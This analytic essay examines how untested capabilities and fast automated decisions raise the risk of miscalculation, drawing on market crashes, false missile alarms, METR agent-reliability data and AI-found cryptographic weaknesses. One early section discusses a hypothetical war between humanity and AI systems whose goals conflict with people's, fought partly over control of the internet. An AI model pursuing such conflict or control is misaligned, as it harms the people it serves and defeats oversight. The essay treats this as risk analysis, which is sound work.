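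Simulations provide little evidence of how much suffering a government will accept, because nobody suffers in them. People can be slow to learn even from real fighting. Morgan-Owen notes that years into the First World War, military elites still pictured the war in ways that did not match what was happening.

### A war between AI and humanity

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model to a war without precedent. It considers AI systems with roughly human-level power whose goals conflict with people's, and gives seven reasons why the odds would be hard to judge. For example, nobody knows how to convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a war. The two sides might fight over information or control of the internet instead of territory. Biological and chemical weapons might not harm machines. People also have little insight into how AI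 systems reach their goals, and the systems may behave unexpectedly in new settings.

Goldstein argues that AIs and people may disagree about the odds of such a war even if it might be equally hard for both sides to predict, because they may analyse the same data in different ways, like A and B with their different starting points. People may also assume that machines will always obey, and so treat their own victory as certain. Bluffing could also have a larger effect because there is so much uncertainty to begin with.

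He proposes measuring AI capabilities more carefully and designing AI systems to analyse information more as people do. Measurement looks safer, because if people and machines thought more alike, their estimates would be closer but they might share a mistake about the value of striking first. Neither remedy helps much with people who refuse to believe that an AI could be a party to a dispute.

One reader of an online summary of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* thought it unlikely that all AIs would form one side and all people the other. Goldstein replied that the argument requires only one AI, or several acting together, with enough power to compete with states. Another reader expected a disaster more like an asteroid than a rival, with nobody to negotiate with. If so, better estimates of the odds would not help, because no bargain would be possible.

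### Weaknesses that outsiders cannot inspect

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and exact timelines. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics.

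Outsiders had to judge a capability they could not examine. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which Bitcoin fell sharply, cybersecurity shares rose sharply, and seemingly mixed official messages left even cybersecurity experts struggling to tell how serious the threat was.

Both companies brought forward the switch of their own systems to the new standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027. Because that is expensive, a careful reasoner could infer that they probably take the weaknesses seriously, but not whether an attack would take an hour of computing or a year. A rival government, knowing that the companies had told Washington, might easily overestimate or underestimate how many of its messages American agencies could read. It could protect future messages by switching too, without settling the question, but not messages that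 someone had already recorded.

Anthropic had been more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that a full attack like the one on HAWK is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. A subtle speed-up is harder to verify, and even a computer-checked proof may need an expert to confirm that it proves the right statement.

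A company could prove it had fully broken an algorithm, without revealing its method, by recovering a secret key that a sceptic had created for the test. But the proof would tell rivals which algorithm to study. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so a third might need little more than that hint.

### Whether invention outruns testing

AI could make untested capabilities more common or rarer. If new weapons arrive at a steady rate, the share that is untested at any moment equals the time between a weapon's introduction and its first realistic test, divided by the total time it stays in use.

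| Wait for a realistic test | Time in use | Share untested |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 20 years | 10% |
| 1 year | 5 years | 20% |
| 3 months | 5 years | 5% |

In the second row, AI has halved the wait for testing, but weapons become obsolete four times as fast, so the untested share doubles. That share falls only if testing speeds up by more than invention does.

AI may be doing so in cryptography. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES* reports that Claude completed its HAWK research in about 60 hours, while the scheme was still a candidate in a standards process. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), hopes that such attacks will bring "real confidence" in the problems that survive them. The December weaknesses are less reassuring, because they had always existed and earlier attempts to break those systems had not exposed them to the public.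 Passing a test shows only that a system can withstand attackers about as good as its testers, so even a well-tested system is untested against a more capable AI.

Testing physical weapons still requires ranges, targets and money. The Naval Submarine League describes the extensive and expensive facilities that the US Navy built after the Second World War to test torpedoes realistically. AI can choose more informative tests and simulate many of the rest, but a simulation would have exposed the Mark 14 torpedo's weak firing pin only if someone had modelled the pin's strength correctly.

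AI is least likely to resolve questions about how a whole war would go. Only two atomic bombs have been used in war, so, as Arquilla notes, AI systems learn about nuclear crises by playing wargames. Faster computers can run millions of these games, but this doesn't add any real cases to check them against.

None of this evidence directly compares the pace of invention with the pace of testing. Governments could make this comparison by recording when each weapon or AI system entered service and when someone first tested it realistically. The Mark 14 torpedo, for example, entered service in 1931, about eleven years before Lockwood tested it by firing it at a net.

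## Error rates and decision speed in automated systems

Better testing can reduce the share of decisions that a system gets wrong, but the number of mistakes also depends on how many consequential decisions it makes in a given time. If AI systems judge each case more reliably than people but judge far more cases, miscalculation could become more common.

### How many mistakes get through

Write e for the chance that a decision is wrong and n for the number of decisions a day. The expected number of mistakes a day is n × e. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is

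1 − (1 − e)^n.

A staff that made 100 decisions a day and got 1 percent of them wrong would average one mistake a day, with a 63 percent chance of making at least one on any given day. An automated system with an error rate a thousand times lower, 0.001 percent, would average ten mistakes a day if it made a million decisions a day, and it would have a day without mistakes about once in 22,000 days.

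Many mistakes do no harm because someone catches them before they take effect. If u is the share that nobody catches in time, the number of harmful mistakes a day is n × e × u. A faster system usually leaves less time for checking, which raises u. In the table below, a reviewer takes 20 minutes on average to find a mistake and is equally likely to find it in any given minute.

| Decisions a day | Error rate | Window for checking | Share not caught | Harmful mistakes a day |
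|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 60 minutes | 5% | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 10 minutes | 61% | 0.61 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 1 minute | 95% | 9.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000005% | 1 minute | 95% | 0.05 |

The first two rows have the same number of mistakes, but the second has 12 times as many harmful ones because reviewers have less time. Going faster breaks even only if

old e ÷ new e = (new n ÷ old n) × (new u ÷ old u).

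If the tempo rises by one factor and the uncaught share by another, the error rate has to fall by the product of the two. Between the first row and the last, tempo rises 10,000-fold and the uncaught share 19-fold, so the error rate has to fall about 190,000-fold.

This condition accounts for the number of mistakes but not their size. A system that splits one large decision into a thousand small ones may make more mistakes but do less damage. The condition also doesn't account for how mistakes cluster, and a single fault can cause errors in a very large number of decisions at once.

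### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

A software fault cost Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, more than $460 million in one morning. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a technician had copied new software to seven of Knight's eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code had originally counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was full, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the code.

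When the market opened, 212 customer orders activated the old code. With no working counter, the server kept sending new orders for shares the customers already had. In about 45 minutes it produced over 4 million trades, and the eventual loss averaged about $10 million per minute.

Knight had time to catch the fault before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, its systems sent staff 97 e-mails that named the old code, but Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After trading began, the technology team tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code on those as well. Knight had no procedure for switching the router off.

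Having plenty of time to check for errors therefore doesn't help if nobody checks, and checking under pressure can make things worse. Fast software could also have helped stop the trading. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but no software enforced it. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, so at their average rate of growth they would have hit the limit in about a second.

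### The crash of 6 May 2010

Whereas Knight's trouble came from one firm's broken software, the American market crash of 6 May 2010 came from interactions between systems that mostly worked as their owners had designed them. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission jointly wrote the official report. According to the summary of it in Chilton (2010), *Crash Cart*, one firm used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini futures contracts worth over $4 billion. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500 share index. The program set its selling rate at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

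Trading was heavy that afternoon, which often means there are plenty of buyers, but hardly anyone wanted to keep what they bought. According to the report, as covered in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the futures fell about 3 percent between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, traded over 27,000 contracts and ended up holding only about 200 more. Those trades were 49 percent of the volume, so about 55,000 contracts changed hands in total. Under the 9 percent rule, that volume required almost 5,000 further sales.

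The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points on the day of the 2010 flash crash before recovering to close 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

The blog post *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing* disputes the official explanation, asking why traders desperate to get rid of contracts would have bought 200 more. Navinder Sarao, a London trader, placed large orders on the day of the crash that he intended to cancel. American prosecutors charged him in 2015, and he later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders. If his orders contributed much to the crash, it was partly the result of deception rather than accident.

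### Whether trading halts work

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says that an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds as its price was falling. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The timing suggests that the pause worked, though we can't know what would have happened without it. CME Group was urging regulators to require similar pauses in other markets, so it had an interest in the pause being seen as a success.

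None of the market-wide circuit breakers, which halt all trading after a large enough fall, was triggered that day, according to the official finding quoted in Benzinga's *SEC Report*. The SEC responded with a plan to pause trading in individual stocks after sharp price moves.

A badly designed trading halt can worsen a panic. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 percent fall. The rule closed the market twice in its first four trading days, apparently in part because investors hurried to sell before the next halt, and regulators then suspended it. Pauses that each firm chooses for itself are also risky because buyers disappear if many firms stop at once. The American pause in 2010 was short and applied to everyone trading the contract, which probably helped.

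### False missile warnings

The armed forces have had their own false alarms, and in the best-known cases people caught them in time.

| Date | What the system showed | Cause | What the check found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A large Soviet attack on the United States | A training scenario had got into the live system | Satellites and radars showed no missiles |
| 3 June 1980 | Changing numbers of Soviet missiles | A faulty computer chip put 2s where there should have been zeros | Displays at different command posts disagreed, and sensors showed nothing |
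| 26 September 1983 | Five American missiles heading for the Soviet Union | A satellite mistook sunlight on high clouds for launches | The duty officer doubted that a real attack would begin with five missiles |

In 1979 American officers took about six minutes to dismiss the warning, and by then fighter planes had taken off. In 1980 bomber crews started their engines. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov reported a malfunction to his superiors, though he was far from sure that it was one. Knight made a mistake similar to the 1979 one in October 2011, when it used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million.

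The officers had a few minutes to think, and they had evidence from outside the faulty part of the system. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and the Soviet Union, so the Americans had time to spend six minutes checking the warning in 1979. If policy had required a response within one minute, the same check would have come too late.

These cases are weak evidence that human checks usually work. Even a check that caught only half of such errors would have a one in eight chance of catching three in a row. The sample is also biased, because if a failed check had led to nuclear war, nobody would be compiling a list of cases.

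People can also misread data that a machine has recorded correctly. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computers correctly showed the plane climbing, but crew members told the captain that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. They had only a few minutes to assess the plane, during a gun battle with Iranian boats. An AI that repeated the recorded altitude might have saved the airliner. A human check seems to help mostly when there is time and independent evidence, which an automated check could also use.

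### Why markets are an imperfect guide

Markets supply most of the good data on fast automated systems, but they have features that wars lack. Exchanges can pause all trading at once, and after the 2010 crash they cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. No outside authority can pause two armies, and a missile strike cannot be undone. Investors who think a price has fallen too far can make money by buying, which helps correct the mistake, but a state that sees its rival mistakenly preparing to attack often does best by preparing too.

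Pausing is also more dangerous for a state in a crisis than for a trader, who loses little by stopping for five seconds. A state that stops may give its rival time to move troops or hide weapons, so it has to know that the other side has stopped too.

In other respects markets look worse than war, because ships and armies take days to move, which leaves people time to reconsider, while automated trading does not. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that Cold War crises were managed partly because decisions took hours. It raises the concern that AI will shorten this time, and lists shorter decision times among five factors that recur across the routes from small wars to catastrophe. The paper bases this judgement on historical cases and reasoning about AI, and does not measure how much time leaders have lost.

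### How reliability falls over long tasks

A crisis involves many linked decisions, so AI systems' reliability over long tasks matters, as does their accuracy on single questions. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures this reliability by a model's "50 percent time horizon", which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing.

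*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a simple model of how success rates fall as tasks get longer. In the model, task length is the time a human would need, and an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of it, so doubling the length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25 percent chance of completing a two-day task.

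In February 2026 Ord changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, in which the chance of failing per minute falls as the task continues. That sounds like good news, but for a given 50 percent horizon it means that more of the failures come early, so short tasks are less reliable than the first model predicts. For an agent with a 50 percent horizon of ten hours, the two models give these results:

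| Required chance of success | Longest task, constant risk | Longest task, falling risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than 50 percent ones, a ratio that falls between the two columns. METR could not confidently measure horizons for success rates as high as 95 percent. Ord notes that another curve fits slightly better than the falling-risk one and gives a 99 percent horizon 20 times as long. He calls these figures "deeply uncertain". Before letting an AI agent handle a crisis, a government would need to know the horizons at these high success rates.

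The apparent fall in risk over time may only reflect a mix of easy and hard tasks. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with a 1 percent chance of failure each hour, and half are hard, with a 50 percent chance. The average chance of failure is about 26 percent in the first hour. After five hours, nearly all the surviving attempts are on easy tasks, so the average has dropped to under 3 percent, though no task has become safer. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the usual success curves cannot rule out a constant or rising risk within each task. Running the same task repeatedly can help distinguish these possibilities from a falling risk. Zhao's estimates for five leading models on METR's older data suggest that the risk does not fall, but they depend on assumptions that can't be confirmed from the data, and the results on newer data are inconclusive.

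The latest measurements show fast progress, but also growing gaps in what can be measured. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. Its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities as also "getting harder to measure". A reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that the treatment of human completion times hardly affects the estimated speed of improvement, but that the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in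 either direction.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on work that needs judgement than on tasks a computer can mark. For example, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Assessing a rival's intentions is closer to the work that needs judgement.

### Checking every step

An automated system is much more likely to complete a long task without error if something checks each step before the next begins. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. The 20-disk version takes 1,048,575 moves, and their system made every one correctly. It asked a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for one move at a time, repeating each question until one answer was three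 votes ahead of any other.

If a single answer is right with probability p, and the only rival is one wrong answer, the winner of a vote with a lead of k is right with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k).

For a model that gets 1 percent of steps wrong, this gives:

| Lead required | Expected mistakes in a million steps | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 10,000 | Practically none |
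| 2 votes | 102 | Practically none |
| 3 votes | 1 | 36% |
| 4 votes | 0.01 | 99% |

Each extra vote of lead cuts mistakes about a hundredfold, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Under these conditions, checking can easily keep up with the speed of decisions.

The puzzle suited the method. Meyerson and colleagues gave the model the right strategy, and each step depended only on the position of the disks and the previous move. The errors were also nearly independent. In two runs of 10,000 sample steps, the model never got the same step wrong twice. Where it did tend to repeat mistakes, its answers were often too long or badly formatted, so the system discarded them, though one step still took 18 rounds of voting.

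On METR's tasks, a model's repeated attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which the attempts all succeeded or all failed 83 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent if they had been independent. Voting across attempts can't fix a mistake that a model makes every time, and related models used as checkers may make the same mistake.

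### When one mistake leads to another

Without checks, mistakes can make further mistakes more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without error less than half the time. To find out why, the researchers planted errors in the record of a model's earlier answers. The more errors they planted, the more often the model got later steps wrong, and larger models were no less affected.

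Models that reason at length before answering did not have this problem. GPT-5 completed over 2,100 steps in one go, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, the next best. Sinha and colleagues also point out that small gains in accuracy let a model complete much longer tasks. If steps are independent, raising accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 percent increases the number of steps a model has an even chance of completing from 69 to 693.

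When errors compound, correcting a mistake promptly also prevents some later ones. Suppose a system gets 1 percent of steps wrong until its first mistake, and 10 percent after that. Over 100 steps it makes about 4.3 mistakes on average, instead of the one it would make if the rate stayed at 1 percent. If a checker immediately catches and corrects half of the mistakes, so that only the missed ones affect later steps, about 1.5 remain, which is a reduction of about two thirds.

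Even a system that reasons well can compound its errors when a rival reacts to them. If state A mistakes state B's military exercise for a mobilisation and calls up its own troops, B may mobilise in reply. A would then be correct to conclude that B is preparing for war. The latest satellite pictures would confirm this, so A would have to go back to its first decision to find the mistake.

### Why rivals might spend accuracy on speed

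The examples so far treat tempo as fixed, but governments choose it. Suppose A and B can each run their forces slowly, with careful checks, or fast. A fast side gains 5 from a slow one, which loses 5. An accidental war costs each side 100. The chance of one depends on how fast they both go:

| | Both slow | One fast | Both fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old systems | 1% | 8% | 15% |
| New systems, one fifth of the errors | 0.2% | 1.6% | 3% |

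With the old systems, a side that speeds up gains 5 but loses 7, because it adds 7 percentage points to the risk of accidental war. Both sides therefore stay slow, and the chance of accidental war is 1 percent. With the new systems, a side that speeds up loses only 1.4 from the added risk, so each side speeds up whatever the other does. The chance of war rises to 3 percent, even though the new systems make a fifth as many errors at any given speed.

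In this example, if errors fell more than 15-fold, both sides would go fast but face less risk than at the start. Any improvement between 1.4-fold and 15-fold would leave them worse off.

There is little evidence that armed forces behave this way. Kempkey and colleagues think that smaller wars may push states to deploy AI hastily, but call this "highly conditional", partly because armed forces also want reliable, predictable systems. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, argues that AI shortens decision times and lets errors spread through the targeting process. The paper's list of incidents does not reliably show how often that happens, because it includes the 2015 strike on a hospital in Kunduz, which the American military's investigation blamed mainly on human error.

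### Delays, human decisions and slower crises

If both sides would be better off responding slowly, they could agree to a delay, such as barring automated systems from retaliating within an hour of a warning. With the new systems described above, this would cut the chance of accidental war from 3 percent to 0.2 percent. But each side would gain by secretly keeping the ability to retaliate quickly, and a delay written in software is hard for a rival to inspect.

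Making speed less valuable may work better. If weapons could survive a surprise attack, the advantage of acting fast might fall from 5 to 1. That is less than the 1.4 lost to the extra risk, so both sides would stay slow without any agreement.

Another reply is to keep people in charge of certain decisions. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Mackiewicz wants human verification before lethal actions more generally. People can't review everything, since checking a million decisions a day at a minute each would take about 2,100 people working eight-hour shifts. But they could spend an hour on each of 20 irreversible decisions. Lohn lists fast tactics and slower strategic decisions among the features of cyber conflict, which suggests that software could block an intrusion at once and leave any retaliation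 to people.

A person who has two minutes and sees only the system's own summary adds little. The Biden–Xi agreement doesn't specify how much time or evidence the human should have.

AI could also give people more time to think. A system that compared the 1979 warning with the raw satellite and radar data, and with stored training scenarios, might have found the error in seconds instead of six minutes. Kempkey and colleagues mention that AI tools for managing crises could limit escalation. But leaders will have no more time to think if their government shortens its response deadline because checks are faster.
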